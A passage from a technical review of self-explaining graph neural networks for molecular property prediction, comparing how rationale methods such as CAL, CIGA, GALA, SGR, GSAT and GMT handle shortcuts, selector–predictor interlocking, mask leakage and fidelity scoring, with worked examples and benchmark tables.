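The sum runs over the possible contexts s. It weights each context by how common it is in the whole dataset, whereas an ordinary average over graphs with C weights it by how often it occurs with C. Suppose a network gives nitro compounds a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic if they have a certain ring, and 0.5 if they don't. If 90 per cent of nitro compounds have the ring, the ordinary average is 0.86, close to the prediction for compounds with the ring. If half of all molecules have the ring, the adjusted average is 0.70. Training on random pairs gives nitro compounds without the ring, which the network predicts badly, half of the weight instead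 of a tenth, so errors on them add more to the training loss.

In DIR's diagram, Y is the true label, and the context has no influence on it once the cause is known. Sui and colleagues' diagram replaces the true label with the network's prediction. Their adjustment therefore corrects the network's dependence on the context but provides no evidence about chemistry. Both methods pair a rationale with a different context and keep the rationale's label. This is safe for synthetic motifs but less safe for molecules, because the same group can behave differently on another skeleton.

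The middle term pushes the complement's prediction towards an even split between labels. This target is odd if the complement contains a shortcut, since a shortcut predicts the label in the training data. A selector can satisfy the term by moving the shortcut into the rationale. This also helps with the other two terms, because the rationale then predicts the training labels well and swapping an uninformative complement changes little. Sui and colleagues argue that the rationale will not grow into the whole graph, because the causal part has higher mutual information with the label than the full graph. This can't be true of exact mutual information, since part of a graph can't contain more information about the label than the whole graph. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025), which adapts swapped contexts to numerical labels, allows for a complement with predictive power.

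Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 synthetic graphs with four motifs and two kinds of base. A share b of the graphs with a house motif have a tree as their base, as do 1 − b of the graphs in the other three classes, so there is no shortcut at b = 0.5. GIN alone labelled 96.7 per cent of the test graphs correctly without a shortcut, 87.5 per cent at b = 0.1 and 89.6 per cent at b = 0.9. With CAL, the figures were 96.9, 93.2 and 95.3 per cent, so CAL recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. These graphs are much easier than Spurious-Motif, where GIN scores below 40 per cent, so the gains on the two datasets are not directly comparable. The validation graphs contained the same shortcut as the training graphs, which makes the test more realistic than DIR's. In an ablation that paired each rationale with its own complement, performance dropped sharply but stayed above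 that of the plain network.

CAL's rationales are less impressive. In the comparison by Tai and colleagues, they beat those of attention without a penalty only on Mutag.

GREA, a 2022 method, also adds the vector of one graph's rationale to the vector of another graph's complement. It is trained to predict the right label from the rationale alone and from these mixtures, while keeping the rationale near a chosen size. It does not force the complement to be uninformative. In a batch of 32 graphs, each rationale can be combined with all 32 complements, so the batch supplies 1,024 examples.

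### Agreement within a class and deliberate bias

CIGA doesn't swap anything. Its objective is

maximise I(rationale; label), choosing rationales that maximise I(rationale; rationale of another graph with the same label | label)

subject to a limit on the rationale's size. In practice the training is contrastive: it pulls the vectors of rationales with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The idea is that a cause looks the same throughout a class while the context varies.

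CIGA selects the motif correctly only if the motif varies less than the background among graphs with the same label. If there are two backgrounds and one matches the label in 90 per cent of graphs, two graphs from the same class share a background with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the label has only one motif, any two graphs in the class share it, so CIGA selects the motif. But if the motif comes in two equally common forms, two graphs share the same form only half the time, and CIGA selects the background.

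DisC starts from the opposite assumption, that the shortcut is easier to learn than the cause. It trains one branch to be biased on purpose, with the generalised cross-entropy

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the branch gives to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a graph that the branch already gets right with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93, while a graph with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.32. The branch therefore concentrates on whatever it finds easy. The other branch, which should learn the cause, gives more weight to the graphs that the biased branch gets wrong. DisC also swaps the biased vectors between graphs to weaken the remaining correlation.

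### The variants on the same graphs

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as CIGA, compared these methods on synthetic graphs with three classes. All the methods used a GIN backbone, and every rationale method used GSAT's selector architecture. The motif matches the label only part of the time, unlike in Spurious-Motif. The column headings give how strongly the motif and the base are each associated with the label in the training data. In the two right-hand columns, the base (the shortcut) is more reliable than the motif (the cause).

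| Accuracy, per cent | Motif 80, base 60 | Motif 80, base 70 | Motif 80, base 90 | Motif 70, base 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Selector with ordinary training | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| CAL | 77.0 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GSAT | 80.5 | 78.1 | 48.6 | 36.6 |

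When the motif is more reliable, the good methods reach about 83 per cent, but so does a selector with no causal term or bottleneck penalty, so the gain of 6 or 7 points over ordinary training seems to come from the architecture. When the base is more reliable, every method in the table scores at least 25 points lower than in the first column, except DisC, whose score there was already low. DisC should do best when the base is more reliable, since it assumes a dominant shortcut. Chen and colleagues say it failed because it destroyed too many of the features that the network had already learned. Its results also varied by 8 to 18 points between runs.

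Spurious-Motif is the easier kind of problem, because its motif always determines the label, and the base predicts the label less reliably than the motif even at b = 0.9. Good results on it don't show whether a method works on data where the shortcut predicts the label better than the cause does.

### Why one mixed dataset is not enough

Chen and colleagues explain these failures with a simple example. Two laboratories test the same two classes of graph, and each graph has a motif and a base. The motif causes the label and predicts it equally reliably everywhere. The base is a shortcut whose reliability differs between laboratories.

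| Share of graphs in which the part matches the label | Motif | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Laboratory 2 | 80% | 70% |
| Both, mixed equally | 80% | 80% |

Someone who knows which laboratory each graph came from can see that the motif is the stable part. In the mixed data, the motif and the base are equally reliable. If the base were the cause and the motif the shortcut, the laboratories' columns would swap places, but the mixture would look exactly the same. A method that uses only the mixture must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them, however much data the method has.

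Some methods try to infer the missing environment labels from the data, but the comparison suggests that they don't succeed. MoleOOD scored between 35 and 50 per cent, below ordinary training in all four columns. GIL, which infers the labels in a different way, scored 83.5, 82.7, 51.8 and 40.1, close to the selector with ordinary training.

Generating new environments by swapping has a related problem, because it can remove the true cause's correlation with the label. Suppose the motif is the true cause and matches the label in 75 per cent of graphs in both laboratories, while the base matches it in 90 per cent of graphs in one and 80 per cent in the other. The base is the better predictor, at 85 per cent on average, so a selector may choose it as the rationale. The swaps then combine one graph's base and label with another graph's motif. In the new graphs the base still matches the label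 85 per cent of the time, but the motif matches it only half the time, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues prove this for the swap that DIR and GREA share, which they describe as assembling new graphs. DIR's pseudocode combines predictions instead, but it relies on the same split between rationale and complement.

### The reply in GALA

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions under which they consider the problem solvable. *Variation sufficiency* requires that every shortcut's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments, while the cause's relation stays the same. A skeleton that occurs with toxicity equally often in every laboratory can't be distinguished from a cause, even with environment labels. *Variation consistency* requires that either the cause or the shortcut be the more reliable one in all environments. The paper's formula requires only that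 the two vary by different amounts within a label, which the laboratories above satisfy. The accompanying text makes clear that the order must also stay the same across environments. The laboratories violate this, since the base is more reliable than the motif in one and less reliable in the other.

Their method, GALA, adds an assistant network that should be prone to shortcuts, usually a network with ordinary training. GALA divides the training graphs into those that the assistant labels correctly and those that it gets wrong, and then looks for rationales that agree across the two groups:

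maximise I(rationale; label), choosing rationales that maximise I(rationale from the correct group; rationale from the wrong group | label)

Suppose again that the motif matches 75 per cent of the labels and the base 85 per cent, and that the assistant relies entirely on the base. The base then always matches the label in the group that the assistant labels correctly, and never does in the other group. The motif matches the label 75 per cent of the time in both groups. Two graphs with the same label but from different groups therefore share a motif more often than not, but never a base. For each graph, the contrastive loss pulls the rationale towards those of graphs with the same label but a different assistant prediction, and pushes it away from those of graphs with a different label but the same assistant prediction.

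GALA reached 84.3, 83.7, 76.4 and 72.5 per cent in the four columns of the comparison, beating CIGA by 29 points in the last. On coloured digits converted to graphs, where the colour predicts the training labels better than the shape does, GALA reached 68.9 per cent, compared with 50.3 for DisC, 21.6 for ordinary training and 15.8 for CIGA. On six molecular datasets, GALA beat ordinary training by only 0.8 to 3.8 points.

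However, the two assumptions don't remove the ambiguity. In the same example, the motif is the cause and matches the label 75 per cent of the time in both laboratories, while the base is a shortcut that matches it 90 per cent of the time in one and 80 in the other. Suppose instead that the base is the cause and matches the label 85 per cent of the time in both, while the motif is a shortcut at 80 and 70. Variation is sufficient and consistent in both cases, and the mixture is the same, with 75 per cent for the motif and 85 for the base, so any method must fail in one of them. GALA's theorem resolves the ambiguity with a further condition, that the shortcuts in the two groups of graphs share no information, which amounts to requiring an assistant model that follows the shortcut and not the cause.

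Chen and colleagues expect a network with ordinary training to learn both the cause and the shortcut when the cause is stronger, so the groups would still be correct. But a network trained on identical data in the two worlds cannot behave differently in them. Since GALA did well in all four columns, something other than the two assumptions must have helped, perhaps the tuning or that networks learn some shapes more easily than others. A chemist using GALA therefore needs some outside reason to believe that the assistant model has learned a shortcut.

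### Learning the shortcut on purpose

*Learning from shortcut* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a network picks up shortcuts in its first few epochs, or passes through the data, and learns causes later. Its shortcut-guided method, SGR, trains an ordinary graph network for two to four epochs, then freezes it. For any graph, the frozen network outputs a vector that should mostly describe the shortcut.

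A selector then gives each node a probability of belonging to the rationale, and the loss includes the term

I(rationale; shortcut vector) − I(complement; shortcut vector)

SGR trains the model to remove shortcut information from the rationale and collect it in the complement. As with the bottleneck, training can only estimate how much of this information each part contains. SGR therefore uses a method designed to give an upper bound for the amount in the rationale, which it lowers, and a lower bound for the amount in the complement, which it raises. The other terms in the loss resemble those of GREA and DIR. They cover the prediction from the rationale alone, the prediction from the rationale plus another graph's complement, the rationale's size, and the mean and variance of the difference between the two predictions.

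To test the timing assumption, Yue and colleagues built a balanced set of 3,000 graphs from Spurious-Motif and added 1,000 graphs that all had a ring on a tree. After two epochs, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but still high on the balanced ones. The same happened when the added graphs had rings on ladders or on wheels. These results fit the assumption, but the added graphs also make rings half of the training set, so a network that simply favoured the most common class would do better on them too.

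Yue and colleagues report that SGR beat DIR, DisC, CAL and GSAT on Spurious-Motif, both in accuracy and in the share of correct edges among the top five. On a molecular dataset, they trained the shortcut network for between one and ten epochs before freezing it. SGR's score rose up to the third epoch and then fell, which suggests that with longer training the network captures causes as well as shortcuts. Without the shortcut term, SGR did about as well as CAL. Adding the term to CAL with a GCN backbone raised CAL's scores on molecular datasets by an average of 2.82 per cent.

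Like the method of Yu and colleagues, SGR weights the node vectors after message passing, so a selected atom can carry information about its unselected neighbours, and only the shortcut term counteracts this.

Yue and colleagues warn that the main risk with SGR arises when a dataset has no strong shortcut. The first thing a network learns may then be the real cause, which SGR will push out of the rationale. They advise developers to train a simple rationale network first and use SGR only if its performance drops sharply on out-of-distribution data. That check requires labelled data from outside the training distribution, which a developer would also need to tune λ in DIR or to choose the assistant in GALA.

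## How do the selector and the predictor depend on each other?

The selector learns mainly from the predictor's loss, without ever being given the correct rationale, so it can find the right bonds only if the predictor can use them. The predictor in turn learns from whatever the selector passes on. Penalties and swapped contexts change this mutual dependence but don't remove it.

### Why the two parts train together

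Post-hoc explainers avoid the circle by freezing the predictor. Miao and colleagues write their procedure as two separate optimisations:

1. choose the predictor f to maximise I(f(graph); label)
2. keep f fixed and choose the selector to maximise I(f(subgraph); label), within some limit on the subgraph

Miao and colleagues call the second line a one-step projection. The first line finds the best network without a limit on information, and the second moves once from there to the nearest solution that respects the limit. The predictor f is not adjusted afterward, although the best predictor for subgraphs may be quite different from the best one for whole graphs. With sum pooling, for instance, a three-atom fragment gives a pooled vector much smaller in magnitude than that of the 30-atom molecule it came from, and the frozen network was never trained on such vectors. GNNExplainer's training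 loss on BA-2Motifs stayed high, which Miao and colleagues attribute to this mismatch.

Explanation quality also depends on which network the user happened to train, even when every network predicts well. The networks of Miao and colleagues had accuracies of about 100 per cent on BA-2Motifs and 90 per cent on Mutag. The backbone matters too. PGExplainer's explanation AUC on BA-2Motifs was 84.6 with GIN, but *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) reports 48.8 with PNA, which is no better than random. On Mutag the AUC was higher with PNA, at 76.0 compared with 60.9 with GIN.

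### Interlocking

Joint training has the opposite problem, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, analysed for text. (They are not the group behind the 2020 graph bottleneck.) In their example a text has two sentences, and one predicts the label better than the other. The selector passes one sentence to the predictor. The losses are invented:

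| Loss | Predictor trained on the better sentence | Predictor trained on the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector starts by picking the worse sentence. The predictor adapts to it, and the loss falls to 2. Switching to the better sentence would now raise the loss to 10, because the predictor hasn't been trained on it. Training therefore keeps the selector on the worse sentence, and the predictor adapts to that sentence even more. Neither part can lower the loss by changing alone, so the pair never reaches the loss of 1.

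Yu and colleagues trace this to the shape of the objective. Let π be the probability of picking the better sentence. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of its losses on the two sentences, so it is a straight line in π. If the two predictors in the table were the only ones possible, the lines would be 20 − 19π and 2 + 8π. The selector's objective is the loss under the best predictor for each π, which is the lower of the two lines. It rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. The minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave (it curves or bends downwards), so its low points lie at the ends. A selector that starts with π below two-thirds therefore moves towards π = 0, where it always picks the worse sentence.

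The same could happen with molecules. If the selector at first keeps a common ring that often accompanies a nitro group, the predictor learns to treat the ring as a sign of mutagenicity. The selector's loss then rises whenever it selects a nitro group without the ring, because the predictor has had little training on such subgraphs.

Soft attention gives the predictor a weighted mixture of both sentences, so it trains on both. Yu and colleagues prove that this objective is convex under fairly strong assumptions about the loss, so every local minimum is global. But the minimum usually gives some weight to each sentence, because the predictor does better with a mixture, and the worse sentence can get the larger weight.

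### Remedies, and whether they carry over to graphs

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, trains two predictors. One receives only the selected words, and the other receives the whole text with soft attention weights, which also serve as the selection probabilities. Training penalizes differences between the two predictions. After training, A2R discards the soft predictor. Other text methods also try to keep the predictor from adapting entirely to a poor selection, by adding a module that processes the unselected words or the full text.

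The learning rates of the selector and predictor also matter, because a predictor that learns slowly has less chance to settle on a bad early selection. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained the basic text model with different learning rates and compared its rationales with human annotations. With the selector's rate fixed at 0.0005, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 55.7 when the predictor used the same rate and 72.9 when it used a fifth of that rate.

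Tuning two rates is laborious, so Liu and colleagues made the two parts share one encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. The encoder then processes full texts for the selector and fragments for the predictor, which should stop it from specialising in the fragments. Their FR method raised the F1 score by up to 10.3 per cent over earlier methods. They also prove that the shared encoder prevents correct predictions from uninformative words, but the proof assumes that the model has already reached the best possible loss. Interlocking is a failure to reach that loss, so the proof gives little evidence that sharing an encoder prevents it.

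GSAT contains versions of two of these remedies. Its selector and predictor share every layer except the last ones, and the keep rate r starts at 0.9, so the predictor begins with nearly complete graphs. The penalty also pulls unselected edges back towards r, so the predictor keeps training on every part of the molecule. A selector that deletes edges outright lacks this protection. DIR, for example, trains its rationale classifier only on a fixed share of top-ranked edges. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Mutag with PNA, its explanation AUC averaged 87.6 with a standard deviation of 27.9, figures that nine runs near 97 and one near 4 would produce. Interlocking could cause one such failure in ten runs, but so could other kinds of bad luck.

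GSAT can hardly use different learning rates for the selector and the predictor, because the two are mostly one network. It can still use a warm start. The pretrained version, GSAT*, ranked the motif's edges much better on Spurious-Motif, but with GIN it predicted less accurately, perhaps because the pretrained network had already learned the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues suspect that one encoder cannot serve both the selector and the predictor well, since it has to handle ordinary graphs in one pass and weighted graphs in the next. But when they froze GSAT's selector and trained a new, separate predictor for it, accuracy on Spurious-Motif with GIN changed by −0.9, +1.5 and +2.4 points at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all within the variation between runs. Sharing an encoder therefore seems to have little effect on GSAT's accuracy.

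### Does the predictor see only the rationale?

Yu and colleagues argue that hard selection has an advantage over attention because it guarantees that an unselected word contributes nothing to the prediction. They call this certification of exclusion. Many graph methods lack this guarantee. In GSAT, for example, information gets past the mask in at least three ways.

At r = 0.7, the unselected edges are kept in about 70 per cent of the training draws. After training, common implementations use p as the edge weight, so these edges carry messages at about 70 per cent of full strength. The predictor then receives the whole molecule, with some bonds weighted slightly more than others.

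GSAT applies its mask only to the bonds and leaves the atom features unchanged. Even the version that assigns probabilities to atoms uses those probabilities only to compute bond weights. If the mask deleted every bond, the predictor would still receive all the atoms, and with sum pooling it could count the nitrogens, oxygens and chlorines. Those counts could be quite informative about a property that depends partly on composition. GSAT's penalty doesn't measure this information, because the penalty is a sum over edges.

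The selector computes its scores from the whole graph. GSAT computes the weight of a bond after message passing over the complete molecule, so with two layers the weight depends on atoms up to two bonds away from either end. A weight of 0.9 instead of 0.8 can therefore give the predictor information about a neighbouring group that the mask has suppressed. A hard mask leaks less in this way, but the choice of bonds still carries information from the whole graph, and at worst it can encode the label.

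The 2020 graph bottleneck leaks in another way, through the mixed atom vectors described earlier.

Chen and colleagues report that GSAT's released code computes the penalty from unnormalised attention values instead of the probabilities in the formula. They also report that GSAT's developers acknowledged this and kept the version that worked better in their tests. Chen and colleagues used the formula as written and found the two versions about equally good.

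Reducing leakage can worsen interlocking. The weight left on unselected edges keeps the predictor training on the whole molecule, but it also lets the whole molecule influence the prediction. Newer designs mostly try to reduce this leftover weight. For example, the 2025 penalty of Obadic and colleagues pushes weights towards 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues (2026) multiply the weights over repeated passes, so an edge that gets 0.7 in each of three passes ends at 0.34, while one that gets 0.95 ends at 0.86.

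### Average subgraph or average prediction?

Chen and colleagues identify another mismatch, between the meaning of the weights and the way the predictor uses them. If p is the probability of keeping an edge, the selector defines a probability for every possible subgraph, and the prediction should be the average over all of them:

F(p) = Σ over subgraphs S of f(S) × Π p(e) for the edges in S × Π (1 − p(e)) for the edges not in S

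They call this the subgraph multilinear extension (SubMT), because F is linear in each edge's probability when the others are fixed. Computing it exactly takes 2^m runs of the predictor for a graph with m edges. They say existing networks instead run the predictor once on the average subgraph, in which each edge's weight is its probability. The two results agree only if the predictor is linear in the edge weights.

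They disagree even for a very simple network. Suppose an edge with probability 0.5 joins two atoms, u and v. Atom u has the value 1, and each layer of a two-layer linear network passes values across the edge unchanged. After two layers, u's value has gone to v and come back, crossing the edge twice.

- On the average subgraph, the edge has weight 0.5 and the value that returns is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
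- With sampling, the edge is present half the time and the value returns in full. The other half of the time nothing returns. The average is 0.5.

With k crossings of an edge, the average subgraph gives p^k, whereas sampling gives p regardless of k. For an unimportant edge with p = 0.7 and four crossings, the values are 0.24 and 0.7.

In linear networks, the effect arises in fewer cases than the published proof suggests. The proof raises each entry of the adjacency matrix to the power k, but a linear network raises the whole matrix to that power. If a message travels over two different edges, each with weight 0.5, its average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 both on the average subgraph and over samples, because the draws are independent. The gap comes only from messages that cross the same edge more than once, and only if both directions share one draw. Real networks are nonlinear, which adds other gaps.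 For example, a unit that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) responds only when edges a and b are both present. With both weights at 0.5, it outputs 0 on the average subgraph but averages 0.25 over samples.

Whether this is an error depends on what the weights mean. If they are only edge strengths, running the network on the average subgraph is a legitimate model, not an approximation of another one. This defense is hard to apply to GSAT, because its information penalty treats p as a probability. The criticism applies less to GSAT during training, when it draws a random weight for each edge. But it draws only once per pass, and at its usual temperature most weights lie between 0 and 1, so the predictor gets little training on real subgraphs, where each edge is either present or absent.

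### GMT

Chen and colleagues' remedy is the Graph Multilinear Network (GMT), which has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights only in the first layer, so that no message is weighted twice. This makes the result linear in the weights if the rest of the network is linear. But the remaining layers then pass messages over every bond at full strength, so GMT-lin closes the gap by letting more of the unselected graph influence the prediction.

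GMT-sam approximates the average by sampling:

1. The selector computes a probability for every edge, as in GSAT.
2. The method draws several subgraphs, up to 200 in the settings tried, with every edge either fully present or absent. Gradients pass through the draws by means of the Gumbel trick and a straight-through estimator, which uses the hard value in the prediction and the soft value in the gradient.
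3. The predictor processes each subgraph, and the model averages the predictions and computes the loss.
4. Once the selector is trained, the method freezes it and trains a new predictor on its weights, which removes the need for repeated sampling afterwards.

Post-hoc explanation freezes the predictor and fits a selector to it. It is safer to freeze the selector and fit a new predictor, because the predictor then learns from the kind of input it will get.

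A theorem bounds the sampling error. For two classes and 100 draws, the average is within 0.2 of the exact value with a probability of at least 63 per cent. This guarantee is loose, and the error is normally far smaller. The theorem's further conclusion, that the behaviour is faithful, holds only if the predictions are close to the true label probabilities. Sampling only brings them close to F, which can be wrong if the selector or the predictor is.

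More sampling also made training harder. GSAT's penalty is zero if every edge has p = r, and Chen and colleagues found that GMT-sam could collapse to this useless solution, especially on very easy or very hard tasks. Early in training all the probabilities are similar, so the average includes many different subgraphs and gives only a weak signal about any one edge. Their warm-up starts r at 1.0, uses a larger penalty at first and initially draws only one subgraph per graph. GMT-sam needed this warm-up on BA-2Motifs and the handwritten digits with GIN, and on one particle-physics dataset.

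### Counterfactual fidelity

If a rationale is faithful, changing it should change the prediction. Chen and colleagues measure this with counterfactual fidelity. A network has fidelity ε if its predictions differ by at least εδ for any two graphs whose true label probabilities differ by at least δ. Accurate predictions guarantee some fidelity. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.6 apart and each prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, the predictions must be at least 0.4 apart.

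Checking all pairs of graphs is infeasible, so the practical test disturbs the mask. It replaces the selector's raw scores with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation, and measures how much the prediction changes. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, the change for GSAT was two to three times smaller than for GMT-sam with 10 or 100 draws. With other measures of distance, the gap reached a factor of ten. GSAT's predictions therefore depend much less on its mask than GMT-sam's do, as expected if most of the molecule passes through the mask.

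However, the size of the disturbance depends on the method's own scores. If a selector's raw scores are all nearly equal, their replacements are too, and the prediction hardly changes. Part of the gap may therefore come from a wider spread in GMT-sam's scores. The test also doesn't show whether the mask is correct, because a network that relied entirely on a wrong subgraph would do well on it.

GMT-lin had higher fidelity than GSAT on three of five node-classification datasets and lower fidelity on the other two, and their accuracies were within half a point of each other.

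### What GMT gained

Each cell in the table gives the average for GSAT, then for GMT-sam. Prediction scores are accuracies, except for MolHIV, where they are AUCs. Graph-SST2 consists of sentences converted into graphs and labelled by sentiment.

| Dataset | Explanation AUC, GIN | Explanation AUC, PNA | Prediction, GIN | Prediction, PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 → 99.6 | 89.4 → 99.6 | – | – |
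| Mutag | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.0 → 99.9 | – | – |
| Digits | 80.5 → 86.5 | 85.7 → 87.3 | 96.2 → 96.5 | 93.7 → 95.8 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 74.5 → 85.5 | 79.8 → 88.3 | 47.5 → 60.1 | 68.4 → 72.0 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 73.0 → 84.7 | 79.8 → 86.6 | 43.6 → 54.3 | 67.8 → 69.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 65.3 → 73.5 | 80.7 → 85.3 | 45.4 → 55.8 | 51.5 → 67.9 |
| MolHIV | – | – | 76.1 → 77.2 | 79.8 → 80.6 |
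| Graph-SST2 | – | – | 83.1 → 83.6 | 80.9 → 82.4 |

GMT-sam is ahead everywhere, but its large gains are on Spurious-Motif, and its lead on MolHIV is about one standard deviation. On three-dimensional data, it raised explanation AUC over LRI-Bernoulli from 89.2 to 93.9 on SynMol and from 54.9 to 60.0 on PLBind, the protein-binding task, but hardly changed it on one of the two particle-physics datasets. Its prediction AUC on PLBind was 87.2, compared with 85.8 for LRI-Bernoulli and 85.3 for ordinary training, with deviations of up to 2 points.

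GMT-sam's explanation gains on Spurious-Motif depend on which GSAT scores are the baseline. Chen and colleagues reran GSAT and got lower scores than Miao and colleagues published in 2022. With PNA at b = 0.9, the published GSAT score is 88.7, above GMT-sam's 85.3. GSAT*, the pretrained version, has a published explanation AUC at or above GMT-sam's in all six Spurious-Motif columns (two backbones, three values of b). For ranking edges, a warm start seems to do about as well as drawing a hundred subgraphs. It is also faster, since GSAT took 0.7 seconds per epoch on BA-2Motifs with GIN and GMT-sam took 6.3.

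The accuracy gains are more robust, since GMT-sam also beats the published GSAT and GSAT* figures at every value of b. They have a surprising source. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of passing the frozen selector's weights to the new predictor, and the results with GIN were:

| Accuracy on Spurious-Motif, per cent | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
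| GMT-sam, soft weights as they are | 47.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 |
| GMT-sam, highest weights set to 1 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| GMT-sam, lowest weights set to 0 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

With ordinary soft weights, GMT-sam predicts no better than GSAT, although its selector ranks the edges better. Setting the highest weights to 1 raises accuracy at b = 0.7 and 0.9 but not at b = 0.5. Deleting the lowest-ranked edges raises accuracy by 10 to 15 points at all three values of b, presumably because information about the base graph can no longer reach the predictor through them. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from blocking this information, and the more accurate averaging helps mainly by improving the choice of edges to delete. GSAT's accuracy barely changed when its predictor was retrained, but this is a fair comparison only if its lowest-ranked edges were also deleted.

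Chen and colleagues chose among these options by validation score. The validation graphs in Spurious-Motif contain no shortcut, so this favours the option that blocks the shortcut. A developer without such data might well have kept the soft weights.

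## How are rationales scored, and how stable are they?

If much of a molecule can reach the predictor despite the mask, the highest-ranked bonds may have little to do with the prediction. Researchers test for this by altering the graph and measuring how much the prediction changes. They also check whether the rationale matches annotated functional groups, and whether rerunning the network, or training a second one on the same data, gives the same bonds.

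### Sufficiency and necessity

A rationale is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the complement changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the rationale does. A faithful rationale is both. Nobody can try every possible change, so each score uses a limited set. Write R for the rationale, C for the complement and p for the probability that the network gives to the label it predicted on the whole graph G. The two most common scores are

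Fid− = | p(G) − p(R) |

Fid+ = | p(G) − p(C) |

A low Fid− indicates sufficiency and a high Fid+ indicates necessity. Both scores delete a large part of the graph at once, which leaves a fragment unlike the training graphs. The random-edge versions, called robust fidelity, delete each edge with a fixed probability and average over many draws:

RFid− = average of | p(G) − p(G without some random edges of C) |

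RFid+ = average of | p(G) − p(G without some random edges of R) |

An invented graph has two edges in the rationale and two in the complement. The network gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 on the whole graph, 0.8 on the rationale alone and 0.3 on the complement alone, so Fid− is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and Fid+ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Deleting either rationale edge alone lowers the probability to 0.7, and deleting either complement edge alone changes nothing. If RFid+ deletes each rationale edge with probability 0.3, exactly one is missing in 42 per cent of draws and both are missing in 9 per cent, so RFid+ is 0.42 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.6, or about 0.14. Deleting complement edges at the same rate gives an RFid− of 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009. The necessity score therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.14 even though the network and the rationale are unchanged.

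Some papers compare predicted labels instead of probabilities, so Fid− is the share of graphs whose predicted label changes when the network receives only the rationale.

For a rationale network, p(R) normally comes from running the whole network, including the selector, on the fragment. The selector may pick different edges in the fragment than it did in the full molecule, so the score partly measures the selector's stability.

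Fid− also favours large rationales, since a rationale that contains the whole graph always scores 0. In Tai and colleagues' 2026 experiments, attention without a penalty had the best Fid− of four methods on Mutag, with 0.37 per cent of labels changed. But its edge weights averaged 89 per cent, so it had removed very little. Tai and colleagues add that Fid+ is less reliable than Fid−, because the network trains on rationales but never on their complements.

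### Agreement with annotated groups

The explanation AUC measures plausibility, which is agreement with what experts expect. If a network predicts mutagenicity from a skeleton that happens to accompany the label in its training data, and highlights that skeleton, its rationale is faithful but has a low AUC. A rationale can also have a high AUC without being faithful. GSAT's AUC on Mutag is 99, but its predictor still receives much of the rest of the molecule, so the score can't show that the prediction depends on the nitro group.

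The annotations on Mutag are also doubtful. Researchers disagreed over carbon rings, and they applied one general rule to thousands of molecules. Toxicologists know of other mutagenic structures, such as epoxides and large fused aromatic rings, and an amino group is suspect mainly when it is attached to an aromatic ring. A molecule can therefore contain an annotated group but be mutagenic for another reason. If a network correctly highlights an epoxide in such a molecule, its AUC falls.

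Benzene and 3MR are safer in this respect because the presence of the ring defines the label. But finding a ring is much easier than finding the cause of a biological effect.

Tai and colleagues acknowledge that an AUC is only as reliable as its annotations. They cite their own 2025 study as evidence that the annotations in their four datasets match what rationale networks use, but such a match doesn't settle whether the annotated atoms cause mutations.

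### Comparison with random subgraphs

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested whether built-in rationales are faithful in practice. They used GISST (Lin and colleagues, 2020), which penalises the sum of the edge weights, and ProtGNN and PIGNN, which compare each graph with learned prototypes of every class. PIGNN has two versions, P and T. The datasets were MUTAG, with 188 molecules; BBBP, with 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier; BA-2Motifs; and BaMS, a synthetic set in which the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three motifs.

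Their most useful step was to compute every score again for a random subgraph of the same size. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs. Here Fid− and Fid+ count the graphs whose prediction switches between right and wrong.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Fid−, rationale | Fid−, random | Fid+, rationale | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, BBBP | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
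| PIGNN-P, BBBP | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, MUTAG | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GISST, BA-2Motifs | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PIGNN-P, BA-2Motifs | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN-P, BaMS | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

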